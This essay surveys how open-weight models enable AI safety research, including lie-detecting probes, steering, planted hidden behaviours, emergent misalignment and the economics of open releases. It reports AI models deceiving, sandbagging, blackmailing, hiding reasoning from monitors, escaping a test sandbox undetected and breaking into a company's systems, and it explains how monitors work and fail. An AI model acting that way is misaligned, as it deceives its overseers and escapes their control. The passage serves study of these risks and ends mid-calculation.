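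The same study got many more truthful answers by removing the formatting that marks speaker turns, so that the model just continued a piece of text. This method requires more control over the input than a chat window gives, but no access to weights or activations. It also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5, which the researchers considered too large to load for their white-box tests.

Prompting is much less useful when the transcript would look the same whether or not the model had the property being tested, as in the hidden-goal test by Hollinsworth and colleagues. It also works poorly if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because good behaviour in the test is then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

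### Reading activations: a linear probe worked through

The simplest lie detector of this kind is a linear probe. Suppose one layer of a model produced only two numbers for each answer (real layers produce thousands). A researcher records these activations for many honest and many deceptive answers, then averages each group. Say the honest average is (1, 0) and the deceptive average is (3, 1).

Subtracting the first from the second gives (2, 1), the direction that leads from honest to deceptive. To score a new activation, the researcher multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results:

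score = 2 × (first number) + 1 × (second number)

The honest average scores 2 and the deceptive average scores 7. The midpoint between them, (2, 0.5), scores 4.5, a natural threshold. A new answer with activations (2.8, 0.6) scores 5.6 + 0.6 = 6.2, so the probe flags it. An answer at (1.5, 0.4) scores 3.4 and passes. Raising the threshold to 6.5 would produce fewer false alarms but miss the answer that scored 6.2.

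None of this requires changing the model. The probe learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be deception. If the deceptive answers in the training set were longer, for example, the probe might partly measure length.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a well-known probe in 2025 that reduces this problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The researcher gives the model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement is identical, the difference in activations has to come from the instruction. The researcher then finds the direction by logistic regression instead of subtracting the averages. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that looks for the weighting that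 best separates the two groups.

Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe scored above 0.96 in its original tests, which included models concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The score measures how often the probe ranks a deceptive answer as more deceptive than an honest one, and guessing would give 0.5. But in their own tests on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, the score depended heavily on the kind of lie. It was 0.984 when the model was playing a game that called for convincing lies. When the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the score was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. Rewriting the training instructions to describe lying under pressure raised this score to 0.697.

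To find out what affected performance, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of averaging. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation, and the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. This kind of search is easy with a downloaded model, because nobody has to approve each variation or decide in advance which layers to expose. Performance also depends on the model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights.

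Researchers can also use an open model to analyze a closed model's output. *AgentDecept* (2026) took transcripts of Google's closed Gemini model working as an agent, replayed them through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash, and ran probes on GLM's activations. The probe for falsified claims scored a deceptive transcript higher than a neutral one about 98% of the time. But it detected 56.8% of the falsifying transcripts at a 2% false-alarm rate, and only 18.9% at 1%. The activations are GLM's, so the method can detect signs of deception in Gemini's text but not in any computation that the text doesn't reveal.

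Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more ambitious way to read activations. It makes two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a sentence or more of text, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that text. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description is assumed to be. In tests on Claude, the descriptions for 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark suggested that the model was aware of being evaluated, compared with under 1% for real conversations. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. An outsider with only a readout of a closed model's activations could not use this method, because the copies have to start from the model's weights.

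### Changing activations

A probe shows that a direction correlates with deception, but not that it affects what the model does. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model runs, which they call steering. In the small example, subtracting half of the direction (2, 1) from the flagged activation (2.8, 0.6) gives (1.8, 0.1), which scores 3.7, below the threshold. If the model then answers honestly, and an equally large change in a random direction doesn't have this effect, the researcher has evidence that the direction influences honesty.

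Persona vectors apply the same subtraction to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a researcher starts from a plain description of a trait, collects activations with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other. Without retraining the model, the researcher can then add the vector to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken the trait.

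*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a gentler method to keep a model in its usual role as an assistant. It finds the direction in the model's activations that separates the assistant role from other characters, and sets a minimum value along it based on the range seen in 912,000 sampled responses. The method raises activations that fall below the minimum to that value and leaves the rest unchanged. It had to work on several layers at once to have a useful effect.

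Steering leaves the stored weights unchanged, so a company could offer it as a service. But the user would need to choose the layer, direction and strength, and often try many combinations. The OpenAI interface in the CSET study offered none of these choices.

### Fine-tuning and model organisms

Some safety experiments need only fine-tuning through a closed interface. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's interface to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, which made it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Training it on about 50,000 harmless examples also weakened its refusals, though this was unintended. The researchers wanted to know only how the model's answers changed, so they didn't need its weights.

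Model organisms usually require more. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 hidden behaviours that included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. To plant each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The new models' answers often revealed the behaviour when the researchers asked about it, so the researchers rewrote those answers to remove anything revealing and trained the models on the results. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the models not to reveal it.

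Even if a company agreed to host such training on a closed model, the researchers could not give the finished models to other groups, and sharing them was the main purpose of the project. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 models, along with versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, so that anyone can test a new auditing method on the same targets.

Their tests suggest that finding a hidden behaviour may need less access than planting it. They had an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model and make ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, a black-box method in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on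 documents and then given the weaker of the two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and steering towards honesty cut the agent's overall success to 22.3%.

These figures measure how well one agent used each tool, and a skilled person might get more out of the white-box tools. Anthropic got the opposite result with a model organism made from Claude Haiku 3.5, whose hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor that could read descriptions of the activations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for an auditor using other tools. So internal access can help find a planted flaw, though it didn't look reliable in either study.

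### Emergent misalignment, from a closed interface to open models

Researchers have used nearly all these kinds of access to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in general. In 2025 Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They saw the same effect in open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

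Researchers could discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o through the interface alone, because the evidence was in the model's answers. Explaining it required the model's activations, which only OpenAI had. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, often with a recognisable theme. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful training, selected the 1,000 that had increased most, and steered the model with each. They called the most influential feature a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. This suggested that the harmful training had amplified a character the model had already learned from its earlier training data.

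People outside OpenAI could not check this on GPT-4o, so they turned to smaller open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four of them, with 7 billion to 27 billion weights, on subtly bad medical, legal and security advice. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice in the same fields. Steering gave results much like OpenAI's. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, more than the harmful training had. Steering with random features had almost no effect in the three models for which the group reports that comparison, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would cause misalignment.

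Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material did. The persona explanation may therefore be incomplete, since the form of the training data seems to matter as well as its subject.

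Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They used the model's activations from before the harmful training to measure how close each test question was to the training data. Closer questions got worse answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They also tested whether there is one general direction for misalignment. They extracted a candidate direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice. If the direction were general, removing it should have reduced misalignment, but misalignment increased.

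*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers later traced most of this to the length of the answers in the training data. After they evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then realign it. Wang's group had reported that 200 good examples fully reversed the effect in GPT-4o, but an outsider can't easily check whether answer length played any part in that result.

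The results are also hard to compare because each group used its own models, data and scoring. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) responded to this problem in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets with the same settings, then tested the resulting 104 models for eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They still describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested.

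None of these later experiments can prove what happened inside GPT-4o. But because the weights of other models were available, outside researchers were able to reproduce the effect, test OpenAI's explanation in those models, and find evidence against parts of it.

### Repeating an experiment on the same model

It will soon be much harder to repeat the original GPT-4o experiment. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to start new training either. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and every fine-tuned version of it. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access for longer, but other researchers will have only the published transcripts and scores.

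A company may have good reasons to retire a model, such as the cost of running it, but a newer model is not an exact substitute for researchers. If an experiment first run on a retired model comes out differently on GPT-6, either the original finding was wrong or the models differ, and the researcher can no longer check which. Even before a model is retired, it can be unclear which version an experiment used. Miller and colleagues mention a study of GPT-4's mathematics that had to rely on the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI did not disclose the exact version or its settings.

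Studies of open models can have the same weakness if they use a closed model to grade the answers. Vetter and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and Domingues and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini together with a copy of Llama 3.1 70B that they ran themselves. OpenAI will shut down both mini models on the same day as GPT-4o. Other researchers can still retrain the open models after that, but Llama will be the only one of the three graders still generally available. Earlier work found that misalignment rates shift substantially with the choice of grader, so replacing the other two could change the results.

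### Why closed developers use other companies' weights

Anthropic can read and change Claude's activations, but it has publicly demonstrated some of its best-known safety methods on other companies' models. Researchers in its fellowship programme developed persona vectors on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. With *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software that partly maps the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Researchers can then alter a feature and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic had already used the tools on Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

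The practice continued in 2026. *AuditBench* came from a team that included Anthropic staff and members of the fellowship programme. The team used a version of Claude without refusal training to write the example conversations, but planted the behaviours in Llama and Qwen models. When Anthropic published its method for turning activations into text, it also released the code and trained versions for several open models. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration on an interpretability website, lets visitors try the method on a Llama model with 70 billion weights and a Gemma model with 27 billion.

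Anthropic could have run the experiments on Claude, but it needed these models so that other people could repeat the work. Sharing a modified Claude in the same way would mean publishing Claude's weights. If Meta, Google and Alibaba stopped releasing open models, Anthropic could continue its internal research, but outsiders would have to test its new methods on older open models or accept its results on trust. This is already the case with the Claude Haiku 3.5 audit. Anyone can try the method on Llama, but only Anthropic can check whether it finds the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts.

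## How much safety research depends on new or frontier-size weights

Researchers who need weights can often use a small or old model, though some companies have doubted that such models are good enough. In 2023 Anthropic said that a major reason it existed was the need to do safety research on frontier systems, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. A 2026 analysis on the online forum LessWrong used the published record to test whether progress in AI safety requires progress in AI.

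### What 521 pieces of safety research needed

The analysis covered 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how much each one's central result depended on the best AI available at the time. It found too little evidence to rate 44 of them and gave the other 477 a score from 1 to 4.

| Score | What the central result needed | Share of the 477 | Example |
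|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI model | 12.4% | Mathematical definitions of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted |
| 2 | A smaller, older or specialised model | 52.0% | A training method for robustness, demonstrated on Llama 2 7B and two smaller models |
| 3 | A weaker model, though stronger ones improved the work | 32.9% | Tests of whether AI agents resort to blackmail |
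| 4 | A frontier model | 2.7% | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules before it answers |

64.4% of the contributions needed neither a frontier model nor help from a stronger one, and only 13 needed a frontier model. A contribution did not score a 4 just for using one. For example, the blackmail tests included Claude Opus 4 and o3, which were among the best models of 2025, but DeepSeek-R1 also blackmailed in 79% of trials of the main scenario, so researchers could have found the behaviour with that open model alone.

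Scores varied widely by type of research. All 43 theory papers scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers. Of the papers on evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% scored 3. Work on control and monitoring, which studies how to supervise an AI that may be working against its users, had the largest frontier-dependent share, at 8.9%. That makes sense, because a model too weak to get around a safeguard can't test it well.

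The interpretability figure matters most for the dispute over open weights. Interpretability needs white-box access more than almost any other safety research, but it seldom needs a very capable model, so researchers who can't work without weights may still not need the newest ones.

Papers with more citations per year relied on stronger models more often. Among the 96 scored papers with the most citations per year, 7.3% needed a frontier model and 47.9% benefited from stronger ones. Frontier companies produced 36.3% of the papers whose origin was known but 52.0% of the most cited. Access to better models may lead to more important findings, or papers from famous companies may attract more citations, and the analysis can't separate the two explanations.

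Publishing more weights would have made little difference to most of the 13 frontier-dependent papers, because nine of them came from the frontier companies themselves. The experiments on o1, for example, used the model before its release, when only OpenAI could have run them.

### Most papers used open weights, and few needed the frontier

Of the 330 papers where the models used were known and relevant, 64.2% used both open and closed models and 25.8% used only open weights, so 90% used open weights in some way. Another 8.2% relied entirely on closed models through a public interface, and 1.8% relied entirely on a company's internal models. Among the most cited papers, about 85% used open weights, usually together with closed models.

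Safety research therefore depends far more on open weights than on frontier models. A ban on all open weights would affect most of the field, but few of these papers needed a frontier model.

The 90% figure overstates how many papers needed weights. It includes any paper that compared Llama's and GPT-4's answers to the same questions, which requires only black-box access. The CSET study of open models counted only papers that needed the weights, but it covered AI research in general, so neither source gives the share of safety papers that needed them.

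The 2.7% figure probably understates the need for frontier models, because researchers could only publish work on models they had access to. An academic who wanted to examine a frontier model's activations but couldn't get them would have written about something else or not at all. The analysis also leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where the research that depends most on frontier models is likely to be.

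The scoring also has weaknesses. The author checked ten papers by hand and agreed exactly with GPT-5.6 Sol on five. All five disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, and the model gave the higher score in four of them, so the 32.9% may be too high. None of the ten involved a 4, so nobody has checked the model's accuracy on the category that matters most here. When the author reran the model on 100 papers with instructions that favoured finding frontier dependence, it still gave only 5% of them a 4. It's fairly safe to conclude that such papers are rare in this collection, but the exact figure is less reliable.

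A bigger problem with using these results to predict the effect of a restriction is that new open models kept coming out throughout the period, so a model below the frontier could still be new. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came out in January 2025, the same year as the blackmail study that used it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) lists the open models that followed, including DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and the 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April.

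These arrivals seem to have mattered. The share of contributions scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% before 2023 to 61.3% in 2023, possibly because capable chat models had given researchers new things to study, and it has hardly changed since. The frontier-dependent share fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, perhaps because better open models let researchers do work that had required closed ones. If so, the frontier-dependent share is low partly because of releases that a restriction like Millidge's imagined ban would stop.

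### Who uses the largest open models

By mid-2025, very little safety research had used the full weights of DeepSeek's large open models, R1 and V3, according to a commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's essay about when open-weight models should not be released. The commenter had looked for such research and found people using smaller models instead, either an 8-billion-weight model trained to imitate R1 or Alibaba's QwQ, which has 32 billion weights. Greenblatt had counted help for outside safety research as a benefit that could justify even some dangerous releases. The commenter replied that he overestimated what large models contributed.

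The commenter concluded that publishing the best small model and publishing the best model of any size are separate decisions. Small models become able to help with bioterrorism later than large ones, so companies could keep releasing them for longer and researchers would keep most of the benefit. Removing virology from a small model's training data would also be cheaper, and customers would be less likely to object because they mostly prefer large models.

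Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain and thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would basically not matter. But he noted that researchers used Llama models with 70 billion weights, and he expected them to move to somewhat larger models as the software for handling them improved.

By 2026, some safety research had retrained very large open models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took an experiment run on the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and repeated it on DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights. It retrained the model through Tinker, a hosted service for fine-tuning open models, by adding a small set of new weights and training only those. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tested whether people or models can predict that a set of training examples will cause misalignment, also used Tinker with DeepSeek-V3.1. The study tried a range of training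 settings for the open models. For OpenAI's models, it chose only the number of passes through the data and left the other settings to the company's interface.

Researchers who read or change activations have mostly stayed with small models. In October 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) used only Llama 3.1 8B, which was by then more than two years old. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the same model and Qwen2.5 7B. For *Chain of Risk* (2026), researchers steered three reasoning models towards safer answers, none with more than 7 billion weights. Two were small imitations of R1, so R1's release helped this work through them, as the commenter had described.

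These papers are too few to show how common each practice is, and there are exceptions. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, trained their lie-detecting probes on large models. But Greenblatt seems to have been right about fine-tuning, where a hosted service supplies the hardware, and the commenter's description still fits much of the white-box research.

### The memory needed to load a model

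Hardware explains much of this. To run a model at a useful speed, a researcher has to load all its weights into graphics processor memory. The memory required, in bytes, is the number of weights times the number of bits per weight, divided by eight.

Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, stored at four bits each, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, lists the same figures. The calculation is:

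2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

A processor widely used for AI has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher needs 18 of them just to hold the model's 1,400 gigabytes of weights. The table gives the same calculation for other models, at the precision in which their developers published them.

| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | 80-gigabyte processors |
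|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These figures exclude the working memory needed for activations and the text being processed. Newer processors have more memory, so a group needs fewer of them, but it still has to buy or rent them.

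Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, because it sends the fragment through 16 of the 896 specialised blocks in a layer. This saves computation but not memory, since the next fragment may need different blocks and all of them must stay in memory.

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common way to retrain every weight uses about 16 bytes per weight, because the software also stores the corrections it is making and a running record of earlier ones. For Kimi K3, that comes to 44.8 terabytes, which would take 560 processors to hold. Training a small set of added weights instead avoids most of this extra memory, but researchers still have to load the original model.

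A linear probe takes almost no extra compute once the model is running. Each layer of Kimi K3 produces 7,168 numbers per token, so a probe on one layer needs only 7,168 weights. A service that ran the model and returned its activations would remove most of the hardware barrier for this kind of work, but a service that offers only fine-tuning would not.

Newer small models also reduce the need for large ones. On the general index that *Alignment Forecasting* uses to describe its models, Qwen3.6 27B scores about 37 and the older DeepSeek-V3.1 about 28, both without written reasoning. Qwen3.6 27B fits on one processor, while DeepSeek-V3.1 needs nine. Next year's small models may therefore be more useful to a university group than next year's largest ones.

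This complicates the commenter's proposal to release small models and hold back large ones. If small models overtake last year's large ones, they may also have the dangerous abilities that justified withholding the large ones. A size limit would then protect less over time, and a capability threshold would eventually block small models too.

### Whether small-model results carry over

Researchers lose little by working on small models if their findings also hold for large ones. Sometimes they do, as when Vetter and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's steering results on smaller open models. But they already knew what OpenAI had found, so this was an easier test than predicting a frontier model's behaviour from a small one.

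*Conditional misalignment* gives a more detailed example of a result that holds for both closed models and a large open one. The researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then tried to repair it with examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers, starting with 100 and ending with about 43,000. The repair seemed to work in ordinary tests, where the model misbehaved less the more examples it saw. But some misalignment returned when the conversation opened with instructions for a coding task, even after the largest amount of repair. The pattern was the same in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

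Results from small models can also be misleading. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment appeared consistently in only two of the 12 open models tested. These cases were concentrated among DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights. A group limited to small models might have concluded that the effect was unreliable or hardly existed.

The correlation between model size and the severity of misalignment was 0.67, so size would account for about 45% of the variation in a simple linear model. The sample was only twelve models, and larger models also differ from smaller ones in their training data and design. Vetter and colleagues found misalignment in much smaller models, using different data and scoring, so the search doesn't establish a minimum size. It does show that a negative result on a small model is weak evidence about a large one.

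Large open models also helped the researchers find a remedy. In most cases, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so the researchers could prevent misalignment by stopping training early while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. This required testing copies of the model saved during training. For closed models whose developers don't provide such copies, the researchers suggested training more slowly, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

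The evidence is mixed on whether probes work better on larger models. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did. *Rogue AI agents* reports that deception probes from AISI did well at first and then got worse on larger models and harder tasks. Model size and task difficulty changed together in that work, so it is hard to say which caused the decline.

Even within one small model, a finding may not hold for every behaviour. Earlier work had suggested that logistic regression finds the best directions for detecting a behaviour, while subtracting averages finds the best ones for steering it. Bajwa and Poesio tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern held for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but it reversed for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They traced part of the reversal to the data. If changing the data can reverse a result in the same model, researchers should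 be cautious about assuming that the result holds in a model hundreds of times larger.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a broader complaint in December 2025, writing that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", by which it meant those involving large models, complex environments and long stretches of reasoning by agents (quoted in Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026). Researchers can still use small models to learn how to build a probe or plan a fair comparison, but most small models can't carry out long agentic tasks in complex environments.

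### When models write down less of their reasoning

Access to a model's internals matters less if people can read its reasoning in plain text. Many current safety measures rely on readable reasoning. A second AI reads an agent's planning and actions, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

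According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

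In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all its test runs, and the researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技.

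OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives a reason to expect the trend to continue. It links a model's ability to reason without writing to some design changes and to how well the model learned to predict text in its initial training. Later training can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Companies are unlikely to give up better initial training, so the researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning.

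Monitoring a model's activations is an obvious alternative to monitoring its written reasoning, because the model still has to compute whatever it doesn't write down. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and called white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, a promising backstop that cannot yet make up for losses elsewhere. Companies have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced techniques remain experimental. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that interpretability might one day replace the monitoring of written reasoning, but until then it advises developers to prefer designs that have to write out long chains of reasoning.

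Even the companies that hold the weights have made limited use of them for this purpose. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's account of the model, reports that the company had no promising backup to reading the model's written reasoning, though it was investing in other methods. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, they could not query the main model involved, and neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability. Better access to the model's internals might have helped, but OpenAI said its existing monitor of written reasoning would have caught the break-in more than a day earlier if it had been running.

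White-box research therefore becomes more valuable as models show less of their reasoning, but open weights meet only part of the need. Outside researchers can use an open model such as Kimi K3 to develop methods that a company might later apply to its own models, but they can't use it to read GPT-6 Astra's activations. To develop those methods, they also need an open model capable enough to reason silently. If that ability grows with better initial training, a small model from 2024 will have much less of it to study.

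Kimi K3 may be a better subject for research on silent reasoning. Moonshot's own interface always turns on written reasoning, but a researcher with the weights can change the text the model starts from, make it answer without written reasoning, and record its activations as it answers. This takes at least 18 processors, but running the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B would not be a substitute. If a restriction kept Kimi K3's successors private, research on silent reasoning would probably suffer sooner than most interpretability work.

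## Weighing research benefits against misuse

Research on silent reasoning may need models as capable as Kimi K3, but models that capable may also help someone start a pandemic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is one of the few people who have tried to weigh the two effects in numbers. In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (June 2025), he estimated that open models able to give amateurs substantial help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He still thought releasing them would probably do more good than harm.

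"In expectation" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Such models might cause no deaths in most years, and nearly all of the 100,000 comes from a small chance of a very large disaster.

### Greenblatt's argument

Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt thought other companies had similar models or soon would, and asked whether it would be bad if one of those models had open weights.

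Greenblatt first estimates the harm. He thinks open models at this level would add somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid, compared with a world where companies keep all such models closed behind good safeguards. Covid killed about 30 million people by his estimate, so at $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To justify that on economic grounds, publishing the weights would have to make the economy 0.1% to 1% larger than if companies only sold access to the same models. Greenblatt doubts that it would, so he would call the releases harmful if nothing else were at stake.

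But he thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems take over, and he expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, counting takeover and other causes. Open models could reduce this risk by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by showing the public what AI can do. Greater public awareness might also make it harder for a group to seize power using AI. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from misuse, but says he has not fully justified this.

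Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, because they would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks people who worry mainly about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them, because he estimates that they probably reduce the risk of takeover and a fight with supporters of open weights would be politically damaging. He would rather press companies to keep their existing safety promises, test their models properly and be honest about the dangers. He also wants better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which he thinks could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

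### Where the 100,000 deaths come from

The two figures Greenblatt gives do not quite produce his total:

0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

For pandemics as deadly as Covid to cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, the added yearly chance of one would have to be about 0.33%, which is a generous reading of "somewhat more than 0.1%". Otherwise, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people, or other kinds of harm would have to make up the difference. Greenblatt says that rare, extremely deadly events account for much of the risk and that one widely reported attack could inspire others. His total may be right, but he doesn't show how he calculated it.

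A factor of three is small compared with the uncertainty in other estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. In the model, if AI gave such people substantial technical and planning help and nobody added new protections, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 8,000 deaths a year.

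Righetti estimates an increase of 12,000 deaths, about an eighth of Greenblatt's figure, although he estimates a larger increase in probability. The estimates differ mostly because Righetti expects a less deadly epidemic, with a central figure of 2.5 million deaths. In a worse scenario, where AI also helps attackers identify dangerous viruses, his total reaches 50,000 deaths a year.

Expert surveys of epidemic risk are hard to convert into expected deaths. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The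 extra 1.2 percentage points would mean an average of 1,200 more deaths a year if each epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 360,000 more if each were as deadly as Covid.

In a scenario where AI had raised the risk to 1.25%, the same experts expected it to fall to 0.4% if governments required closed weights for frontier models, companies made safeguards harder to bypass, and DNA suppliers screened their orders. The 0.4% estimate assumes all three measures, so it doesn't show how much closing the weights would achieve alone.

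A laboratory trial gives some reason to think the danger was lower in 2025 than test scores suggested. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe how 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic biology tasks. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 12% and 27% respectively. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

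Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 assumes models that substantially help amateurs. The trial is evidence against mid-2025 models having reached that level, but it doesn't challenge his estimate of what would happen once models do. Late-2026 models are much more capable. The forecasters said that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement, they would raise their estimate to 0.7%.

### The break-even calculation

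If AI is expected to kill 20% of 8 billion people, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To save as many lives as it costs in one year, open release would have to reduce this number by:

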